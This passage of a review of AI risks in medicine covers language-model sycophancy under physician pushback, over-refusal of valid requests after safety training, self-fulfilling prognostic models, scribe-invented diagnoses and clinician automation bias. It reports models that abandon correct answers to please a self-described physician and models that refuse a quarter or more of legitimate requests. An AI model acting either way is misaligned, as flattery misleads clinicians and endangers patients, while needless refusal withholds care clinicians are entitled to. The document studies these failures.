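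However, the training also made the models refuse some valid requests. The researchers wrote 20 valid requests, ten of them based on real FDA safety recalls. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama 3 8B with 12. Chen and colleagues describe this as a successful balance, partly because the models explained their refusals. But refusing a quarter or more of valid requests would be a serious fault in a clinic, and 20 cases are too few to estimate the rate well.

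### Challenging a correct answer

Doctors can also argue with an answer after they receive it. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials on five open models, using 500 questions from US government health websites and a false claim about each. In some trials, the first question included the false claim, and in others the user objected after the model had answered correctly. The table shows how often the model endorsed the false claim.

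| Model | Claim in the first question | Claim after a correct answer | Claim after a correct answer, from a "physician" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.2% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 4.4% | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.8% | 9.5% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 4.5% | 14.1% | 20.8% |

After a correct answer, the odds that a model would switch to the false claim were 2.6 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson. Invented sources made the false claim more persuasive when they appeared in the first question, but less persuasive when they came after a correct answer. In their written reasoning, the models examined the sources more closely in the second case. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions reduced endorsements of the false claim only slightly once the user objected, from 7.8% to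 6.3%.

GPT-OSS-120B's score warrants some caution because the model also judged all the answers, although its judgements agreed well with those of human raters. SycEval, an earlier study that used the same collection of questions, found more sycophancy when the false claim came first, so the effect of order may vary between models.

Repeated pressure can have a much larger effect. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, challenged nine models three consecutive times on 800 medical questions, without offering any new evidence. GPT-4o answered 97.9% correctly at first but kept only 41.5% of those correct answers through all three challenges. It abandoned 16.2% when the user asked it to check again, and 96.2% when the user posed as the chief of medicine. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 each kept more than 86% of their correct answers, so a model with a high initial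 score does not necessarily have this weakness.

### One patient, two sides

A user can also steer a model without stating any belief, by giving it a role. Yu and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who is short but not unusually so. His growth hormone level would count as low in the United States but normal in many other countries. Treatment would mean two years of daily injections for little or no extra height. They gave the case to GPT-4 and told it to respond as the boy's doctor, his insurer or his parents.

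In Kohane's account, reported in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 recommended the treatment in the role of a specialist in children's hormones, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing to pay in the role of an insurance representative. Neither answer required an invented fact. The case is close, and a specialist and an insurer value a possible extra two centimetres differently. The boy's family might see only the insurer's answer and mistake it for a neutral reading of the evidence. Kohane estimates that a 3% fall in approvals across the whole system could redirect billions of dollars.

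The problem remains even when every model is given the role of a doctor. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), another study with Kohane, gave 12 models and 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas. Most models' priorities fell within the physicians' range. But if a hospital used only one model, every patient would get advice based on the same priorities, whereas different doctors would have had different priorities.

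### An illustration of three ways to ask

The following case and answers are invented. A 58-year-old woman has had a cough for eight days. Her temperature and oxygen level are normal, her chest is clear, and she takes citalopram for depression. Her doctor diagnoses acute bronchitis and wants to prescribe azithromycin, an antibiotic. Guidelines advise against routine antibiotics for acute bronchitis, which is usually viral. Azithromycin and citalopram can each disturb the heart's rhythm, and taking them together increases the risk.

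The doctor describes the patient and asks neutrally how to treat her, without mentioning azithromycin. The model answers that she probably doesn't need an antibiotic and lists the signs of pneumonia that would change this advice.

The doctor asks a leading question, writing that azithromycin works well for patients like this and requesting the dose. The model gives the usual dose, along with a statement that many clinicians find the drug effective. The dose is correct, but the answer doesn't mention the guideline or the citalopram.

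The doctor asks for the strongest case against azithromycin, and for anything that would make it the right choice. The model's reply covers the drug's lack of benefit and its risk to the heart. It also includes a question about whether the woman has been near anyone with whooping cough, for which azithromycin is a standard treatment.

The last request works partly because it asks for both sides. A doctor who asked only for objections could get a persuasive list even against a good treatment. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the cases of 67 patients with brain aneurysms and found that no framing consistently brought a model closer to the experts' consensus.

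Doctors may ask leading questions without meaning to. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, found that trainee general practitioners in Germany typically formed their own diagnosis first and then used a model to verify or challenge it. Forming a diagnosis first protects their judgement, but they should leave it out of their first question to the model. If they later object and the model changes its answer without new facts, the change is not evidence that they were right.

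### When the specialist is right

A model that never changed its answer would pass every test of sycophancy but would also ignore a specialist with good reason to disagree. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested for both errors by making the suggested answer correct in half the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. The rates rose to 27% and 98% when the suggestion came from a more credible source. Opus 5 was therefore harder to mislead but also harder to correct. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that several methods of reducing sycophancy often made models worse at correcting their own errors, even when the training targeted both goals.

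A model should change its answer only in response to new information about the patient or the evidence. In the illustration, the advice should change if the doctor adds that the woman's grandson has whooping cough, but the model should still mention the citalopram if the doctor adds only that they have 20 years' experience. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar standard, reserving its top mark for a model that neither gives way nor becomes rigid, and that explains the clinical basis for its disagreement.

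Specialists sometimes have good reasons to depart from a guideline. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) describes a heart patient whose doctor succeeded by reducing the number of pills. The AI systems tested in the paper did not recommend this step. A model that treated the guideline as the only correct answer would have advised against a plan that worked.

Models do not usually appear to follow guidelines too rigidly. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) found that eight leading models recognised the relevant guideline 71.1–89.6% of the time but followed it in only 21.8–63.2% of longer conversations.

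The harm from each error depends on who makes the final decision. Sycophancy is usually more dangerous in a tool that only advises, because a model that agrees with a mistake gives the doctor no reason to stop. If the model instead wrongly sticks to its recommendation, a specialist can overrule it, though this takes some time. But when an insurer's software decides whether to pay for a treatment, the specialist cannot simply overrule it, and a model that doesn't account for good reasons for an exception can keep a patient from getting the right care.

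## Predictions that change the data they are later judged on

Unlike a weather forecast, a medical prediction can affect the outcome it predicts. Doctors choose treatment based partly on the prediction, the treatment influences the outcome, and the outcome enters the records that developers use to test and retrain the model.

Suppose a model labels 100 intensive care patients as unlikely to survive, although 40 of them would live with full treatment. Their doctors trust the model and withhold treatment, and all 100 die. According to the records, the model was right about every patient, but it would have been right about only 60 if the doctors had treated everyone. A model retrained on these records will learn that such patients never survive.

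Challen and colleagues included self-fulfilling predictions like this one in their 2019 list of risks. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how the error could last for years. In their hypothetical case, a patient has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and a model predicts a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. Such patients die without it, and the retrained model lowers their chance to 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, nobody finds out, because none of them receive it.

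The other 60 patients in the first example would have died anyway, but the prediction changed how they died. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, argues that such cases matter morally too. Nothing in the records distinguishes these 60 patients from the 40 who could have lived.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can harm patients and still appear to work. In their example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life, because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and then treats only patients with a good outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre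 has withdrawn it from the patients it helps most.

The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC). Here it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each type, the example works out as follows:

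| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

Thirty more patients die within six months, and the model's score improves because the two groups now differ more.

The proof covers a deliberately simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. Before its release, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, which includes one group and excludes the other. The mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment harms neither group and doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook, the AUC cannot fall. If doctors previously treated everyone, the excluded group can therefore lose the benefit of treatment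 without any drop in the AUC, even if the model was highly accurate on the old records.

Only one group's treatment changes, so a change in the AUC reveals whether that group did better or worse. What a rise or fall means depends on the policy:

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
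| Good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| High risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Calibration is more revealing in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But calibration would also have worsened if the model had helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay well calibrated after release only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where the treatment has no effect. They warn that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring focuses on predictive performance, which can miss this kind of harm.

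How often hospitals meet these conditions is uncertain. Doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, and most models use many features. In simulations, models could be harmful and still have a stable or rising AUC without unusually strong treatment effects, but those simulations used the same simple setting. The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but doctors already use scores for small cell lung cancer that are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment.

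In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science at Edinburgh, imagined a hospital that reserves intensive rehabilitation for the knee-replacement patients with the best predicted recovery. The other patients recover slowly because they get less help, which seems to confirm the prediction. Harrison called these "real issues affecting AI development in the UK". Ian Simpson, also at Edinburgh, said that such models were not widely used in the NHS and that the problem was less acute for diagnostic software. Peter Bannister of the Institution of Engineering and Technology said that more complex situations still need study.

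### When a useful warning looks wrong

A prediction can also prevent the outcome it describes. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in a patient with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure stays up.

Suppose a model that predicts low blood pressure issues 100 warnings, and 60 of those patients would develop it without early treatment. If treatment prevents 30 of the 60 cases, only 30 warnings will appear correct in the records. The hospital may then switch off a model that is helping patients. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians act on the warnings. If they nearly always do, a fall in apparent accuracy may mean that treatment is preventing the predicted cases.

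Retraining on these records can remove the benefit, because the new model learns that the warning signs are often not followed by a bad outcome. Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a similar error in a pneumonia model trained on records from before any model was in use. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals had treated those patients more intensively. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same problem arises when a new risk score replaces one that already guides treatment. The new score can rate patients as low-risk because the old score led to their treatment.

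### Retraining on altered outcomes

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used intensive care records from New York and Boston to simulate the effect of successful warnings. They trained a model to predict death and assumed that its warnings saved some of the patients it had correctly flagged. They then changed those patients' recorded outcomes from death to survival, retrained the model, and reset its threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

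When warnings saved just 5% of the correctly flagged patients, one round of retraining lowered specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. Among 1,000 survivors, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730. The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), reports that the model lost 9–39% of its specificity after being retrained once.

The simulation also assumed that staff neglected some patients whom the model had correctly judged safe, and that 1% of them died as a result. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity was 0.60 with no influence from the model, 0.48 when warnings saved 5% of the flagged patients, and 0.41 when they saved 50%. The tenfold increase in successful warnings lowered specificity by only 0.07, which suggests that deaths from neglect, as well as successful warnings, caused part of the loss.

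One model can also spoil the data for another. When using a kidney injury model prevented some deaths, a mortality model developed afterwards lost 8–15% of its specificity. When both models ran at once, acting on one model's prediction changed the patient's condition and could make the other's latest prediction out of date. This reduced each model's effective accuracy by 1–28%.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, studied wrong predictions that come true because doctors act on them. In their worst case, doctors follow every prediction, and every patient wrongly predicted to die does die. Their data had a death rate of about 10%, and in one experiment the model initially predicted death for 20% of survivors. At these rates, 100 of 1,000 patients would die regardless, and the model would wrongly predict death for 180 of the other 900.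 In the worst case, the next set of records would therefore show 280 deaths instead of 100.

In the simulations, the share of survivors who crossed the threshold and were flagged kept rising with each update, but the AUC stayed about the same because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order. A model that was never updated eventually outperformed one retrained on the altered records, although updating worked better when the records were accurate. The errors grew much more slowly when the simulated doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement.

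*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that complex models deteriorated faster than simple ones when the initial error rate was high, because they fitted the false labels more closely. Frequent updates did more damage when developers discarded older data, since the altered outcomes then made up more of the remaining data.

CHARTwatch warns staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto when a patient on a medical ward may deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34.

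The researchers then simulated retraining with values based on those alerts. In the simulation closest to CHARTwatch, 10% of correct alerts prevented the outcome, and each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, though the changes added up. In Vaid and colleagues' simulation, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one round, even with a success rate of 5%. A hospital therefore needs to estimate the effect for its own model. Updating CHARTwatch once looks fairly safe, but updating it many times without a correction looks unsafe.

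### False entries that spread through records

A diagnosis that a language model invents can cause a similar problem once staff save it in the patient's record.

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-20s in London who was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but a summary in his record, generated by an AI tool called Annie, described chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, and listed doses of drugs he was not taking. It also gave the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". A nurse questioned the diabetes diagnosis at a routine blood test, and the two of them found the summary.

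An NHS representative called it a "one-off case of human error", because a member of staff had noticed the mistakes but accidentally saved the uncorrected version. The software had still generated the false entry, however. That entry presumably led to the screening invitation, though Nolan could not confirm the link.

Reports from August 2026 describe similar errors by AI scribes. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient whose medical letter falsely stated that she had used the drug. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found errors in drugs and diagnoses. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, 47% of the staff who answered a survey said they had seen a scribe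 invent something.

Copying a false entry makes it look better supported. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* relates one patient's account of an AI-written note that gave the wrong start date for symptoms and described new problems as long-standing. Other clinicians copied the errors into later notes, which complicated the patient's claim for disability leave. A reviewer who finds the same statement in four notes may not realise that all four come from one mistake.

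Scribes can also pass on human mistakes. Rabotin (2026) found that they carried interpreters' errors into the notes of simulated consultations in English and Spanish.

Other AI systems may then repeat errors in the records they are given. In a test described in HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), researchers added one fabricated recommendation to each of several real hospital discharge summaries. One of these recommendations advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Across more than a million prompts, nine language models frequently repeated such advice. Because the researchers planted the errors, the test does not measure how often this happens in hospitals. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* warns that invented details could also reach risk models and quality dashboards, which draw on the same records.

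### Remedies and their costs

Hospitals can record what the model predicted, whether the clinician saw it and whether they acted on it. Vaid and colleagues recommend this, but say that hospitals would have to stop using their models until they had built a way to do it. With that record, developers have several options for retraining:

| Treatment of patients whose care the model influenced | Cost |
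|---|---|
| Leave them out | Fewer cases to learn from, especially among high-risk patients |
| Give them less weight | Less information from each case |
| Tell the new model who they are | The model may rely too heavily on this fact and do worse on new patients |

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests the reduced weighting. In the 2020 simulations by Adam and colleagues, leaving out every patient the model predicted would die worked better than more selective methods. In Vaid and colleagues' retraining simulation, neither leaving patients out nor identifying them to the model fully restored specificity.

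Colacci and colleagues removed only patients who had an alert and did not deteriorate. This may remove many misleading labels, but it also removes ordinary false alarms. If 40 of 100 flagged patients deteriorate and the other 60 are removed from the data, the new model will learn that such patients always deteriorate.

Another approach is to keep some decisions free of the model's influence. Adam and colleagues (2022) propose asking clinicians for their opinion on a random sample of patients before and after seeing the model's prediction. This takes staff time, and it measures the model's influence on opinions but does not show what would have happened under different treatment.

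A stronger method is to use the model in some randomly chosen wards or hospitals but not others, then compare patient outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Patients treated without the model may also miss a useful warning. Running the model in the background with its output hidden is cheaper, but it cannot reveal these loops because the predictions never affect care.

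Developers can also predict the outcome under each possible treatment. For the 100 patients at the start, such a model would estimate 40% survival with full treatment and 0% without it, which is more useful to a doctor than "unlikely to survive". Randomised trials provide the best data for this. With ordinary records, developers must assume that the data include every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others. The records must also contain both treated and untreated patients, so developers need to build the model before a policy of withholding treatment leaves no treated patients to learn from.

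Labelling text that software wrote and linking it to its source is the equivalent of recording a prediction. The false summary in London carried a label naming Annie, which helped the patient trace the diabetes diagnosis. But a label does not correct the entry, so staff still have to check it against the original letter or recording and find every later note that repeats it.

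## Why clinicians miss the system's errors

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to catch errors before they affect a patient. US law also relies on this review when it exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. Researchers have tested this safeguard by giving clinicians wrong advice and measuring how their decisions change.

### What a reviewer has to do

To stop an error, a reviewer must notice the wrong statement, doubt it, check it against reliable evidence and then overrule it. A reviewer who manages each step 80% of the time will stop about 41% of errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In the London case of the false diabetes diagnosis, the review reportedly failed only at the last step.

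Time pressure makes errors harder to notice, especially omissions. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* warns that staff under pressure may come to treat the absence of an AI flag as a sign of low risk.

After a long run of correct outputs, a reviewer has less reason to doubt the next one. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. This help corrected 9.1% of the diagnoses, and the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 cases (2.3%). At that rate, a pathologist who spent three extra minutes checking each prediction would need more than two hours, on average, to find one error. Many people would start to check less carefully, usually without anything going wrong.

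Checking can also take a lot of work. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, divides it into three tasks:

1. Confirm that the cited sources exist and contain the claim.
2. Judge whether the model interpreted them correctly, including their limitations and which patients they excluded.
3. Decide whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient.

Following a link is enough for the first task. The last can take almost as much work as answering the question without the model.

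Even a doctor who doubts the advice may hesitate to overrule it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so part of the problem is how doctors respond to advice in general.

### Wrong advice about images

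In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine a patient's next step in care. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

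*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. The last two columns of the table show how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI's finding on it was false.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
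|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but it fully protected readers only in the aneurysm study, where each percentage comes from just 30 readings. The mammography figures compare readings with right and wrong AI suggestions, rather than readings with and without AI, so the gap includes both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

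In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) examined how clinicians perform when AI misses a cancer. Ten NHS breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they assessed the same cases with Lunit, a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that Lunit missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

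When Lunit raised false alarms, however, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. One reason may be that low suspicion scores reassured them. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Lunit marked three areas on a normal mammogram but gave them scores of only 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had marked a false finding on this mammogram without AI, but only two did so with it.

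A radiologist can inspect an area the system has marked and dismiss it, but has no mark to inspect when the system misses a cancer. Taib and colleagues therefore want developers to set thresholds that reduce missed cancers without adding too many marks. Readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

Both mammography studies included far more errors than a radiologist would normally see. In the first, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, and in the second, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers. The studies show that experienced readers can be misled, but they did not measure how often this happens in practice. Readers might be even less alert in a clinic, where errors are rare, but they might also take more care with real patients.

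### Wrong advice in writing

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan first released in 2025, tested written advice. Its 44 doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult a language model's suggestions whenever they wanted. The researchers put serious errors into one group's suggestions for three of the cases. According to Ashoo, that group scored 76%, and the group with unaltered suggestions scored 90%.

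All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and were free to ignore the model, but neither was enough to protect them. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented an even larger drop. Ashoo, however, takes the result as evidence that such training made no difference.

*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a survey of 20 doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each doctor rated four research abstracts that GPT-5 had written in its Thinking mode. Half made accurate claims, and half made false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on the abstract in 31 of the 40 ratings of accurate abstracts and 23 of the 40 ratings of false ones.

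These numbers are too small to establish that the doctors could tell accurate abstracts from false ones at all. Doctors were 1.35 times as likely to intend to act on an accurate abstract as on a false one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 1.85, which includes 1, the ratio expected if they could not tell the two apart.

The survey doesn't establish Yesil's claim that polished prose is to blame. GPT-5 wrote every abstract, so there was no clumsy writing for comparison, and the abstracts that doctors would act on scored no higher for grammar than the others. A simpler explanation is that an abstract contains little that a reader can check. A doctor would have to find the full paper or other studies of the same treatment. The survey measured only what doctors said they would do.

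### Explanations as a safeguard

If software shows the reason for its advice, a clinician should be able to reject a bad reason. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a test of this idea, which Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

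According to The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, the clinicians first assessed two cases without AI and were right 73% of the time. They then assessed six cases with AI predictions. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model tended to predict pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the X-ray. The table shows the change from 73% in percentage points.

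| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models' heat maps highlighted areas unrelated to the illness, such as low-density bones. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the prediction, but the heat maps made little difference. When clinicians saw no heat maps, most of the fall in their accuracy came from diagnosing diseases the patients did not have.

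A biased model can do this kind of harm and still look useful on average. Suppose a model changes clinicians' accuracy as the accurate model did for 90% of patients and as the biased one did for the other 10%, who are all over 80. Without heat maps, overall accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points (0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3), but accuracy for the patients over 80 would fall by 11.3 points. A hospital would have to measure clinicians' accuracy for each age group to find the problem.

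Other studies also provide little evidence that explanations help. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRIs. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some explanations contained errors.

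Clinicians miss errors partly because many explanations do not describe how the model reached its answer. Sánchez notes that software typically calculates a heat map after the prediction, as an approximation, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A language model generates its stated reasons the same way it generates the rest of its text. Explanations are more useful when they point to something the clinician can check, such as a laboratory result or a passage in a guideline.

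### Trials in which AI helped

AI has improved some decisions. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI support increased the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced reading workload by 44%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI also addresses the danger that Taib and colleagues identified. If radiologists had overlooked many more cancers because the AI missed them, more women should have developed symptoms of cancer before their next screening. The rate of cancers found between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which established that AI support was not meaningfully worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

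The AI's influence on where radiologists look may explain both results. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes another eye-tracking study in which AI helped radiologists find cancers and spend more of their attention on suspicious areas. That is useful when the AI marks the cancer, but risky when the cancer is somewhere else.

AI has also helped doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found them in 54.8% of patients examined with AI and 40.4% of those examined without it. But reliance on AI may weaken doctors' vigilance. In a Polish study of 19 doctors, the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% before their clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those months could have caused the fall.

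The results for written cases are more mixed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave complex cases to 50 doctors, half of whom could use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, although GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The doctors gained little from advice that was usually better than their own judgement. Goh and colleagues suggested that some doctors wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

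Sánchez proposes that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A doctor can quickly check a marked polyp, but checking a proposed diagnosis requires much of the reasoning needed to make one. This idea fits the screening trials, and it would explain why doctors neither followed GPT-4's good advice nor rejected bad advice in the Pakistani trial. It doesn't fully fit two later trials that *AI Consilium* reviews. In one, doctors with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions, though they took longer. In the other, from 2026, AI help improved diagnosis whether it came before or after the doctor's own opinion.

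The studies also differed in how often the advice was wrong. The screening trials used systems at their normal error rates and measured the average result, while the automation bias experiments planted many errors and measured the harm they caused. A system can therefore improve care on average and still lead doctors into serious mistakes in the few cases where it is wrong.

### Showing a finding instead of an instruction

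*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether wording could limit the influence of a biased system. In 2021, the researchers showed 438 clinicians eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. The clinicians had to send medical help or, if they thought the man might become violent, call the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary described him as Muslim.

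Some clinicians saw an instruction, such as advice to call the police, while others saw only a flag that the call carried a risk of violence. The advice came from either a fair version of GPT-2, an early language model, or a version that the researchers had trained to recommend calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

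| What clinicians saw | Police for African-American vs white men | Police for Muslim men vs men of unstated religion | Police when the AI suggested it vs when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Fair model, instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased model, instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Fair model, flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased model, flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

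Clinicians who received instructions from the biased model treated the men differently, but those who saw its flags showed no statistically significant difference. The evidence that the flags prevented bias is less certain than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval for African-American men (0.76 to 1.65) includes the effect of the instructions. There is stronger evidence that clinicians were less likely to follow a flag than an instruction.

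Clinicians also followed the fair model less closely when it gave flags. Hospitals might accept this drawback for a decision with a high risk of bias, but not for a warning that is nearly always right and needs a quick response.

### Asking for the clinician's view first

Health Education England describes a design in which the software shows its output only after the clinician has recorded an opinion. The clinician then records whether the AI changed that opinion. This makes any disagreement obvious and leaves a record for later review. Health Education England also acknowledges that clinicians may be more likely to wrongly reject advice that arrives late, and that recording two decisions could be a burden.

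Doctors sometimes abandon their own opinion even after recording it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors to answer 16 dermatology questions each. After each answer, the doctors saw a response from CORA, a system that used the language model Llama 4 Scout and linked its answer to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

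### Links to sources

Chanda and colleagues also asked the doctors whether each linked source supported CORA's answer. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to CORA's answer 76.9% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34.0% of the time if none did. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases where at least one did.

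Links are therefore useful when doctors can tell that a source does not support the answer, but dangerous when a source appears to support a wrong one. The doctors had reason to trust the sources, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought a source supported its answer, compared with 65.8% of the others. The study cannot show that the links caused the doctors to change their minds, since every answer came with sources and some wrong answers may simply have been more convincing.

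### Marking uncertainty

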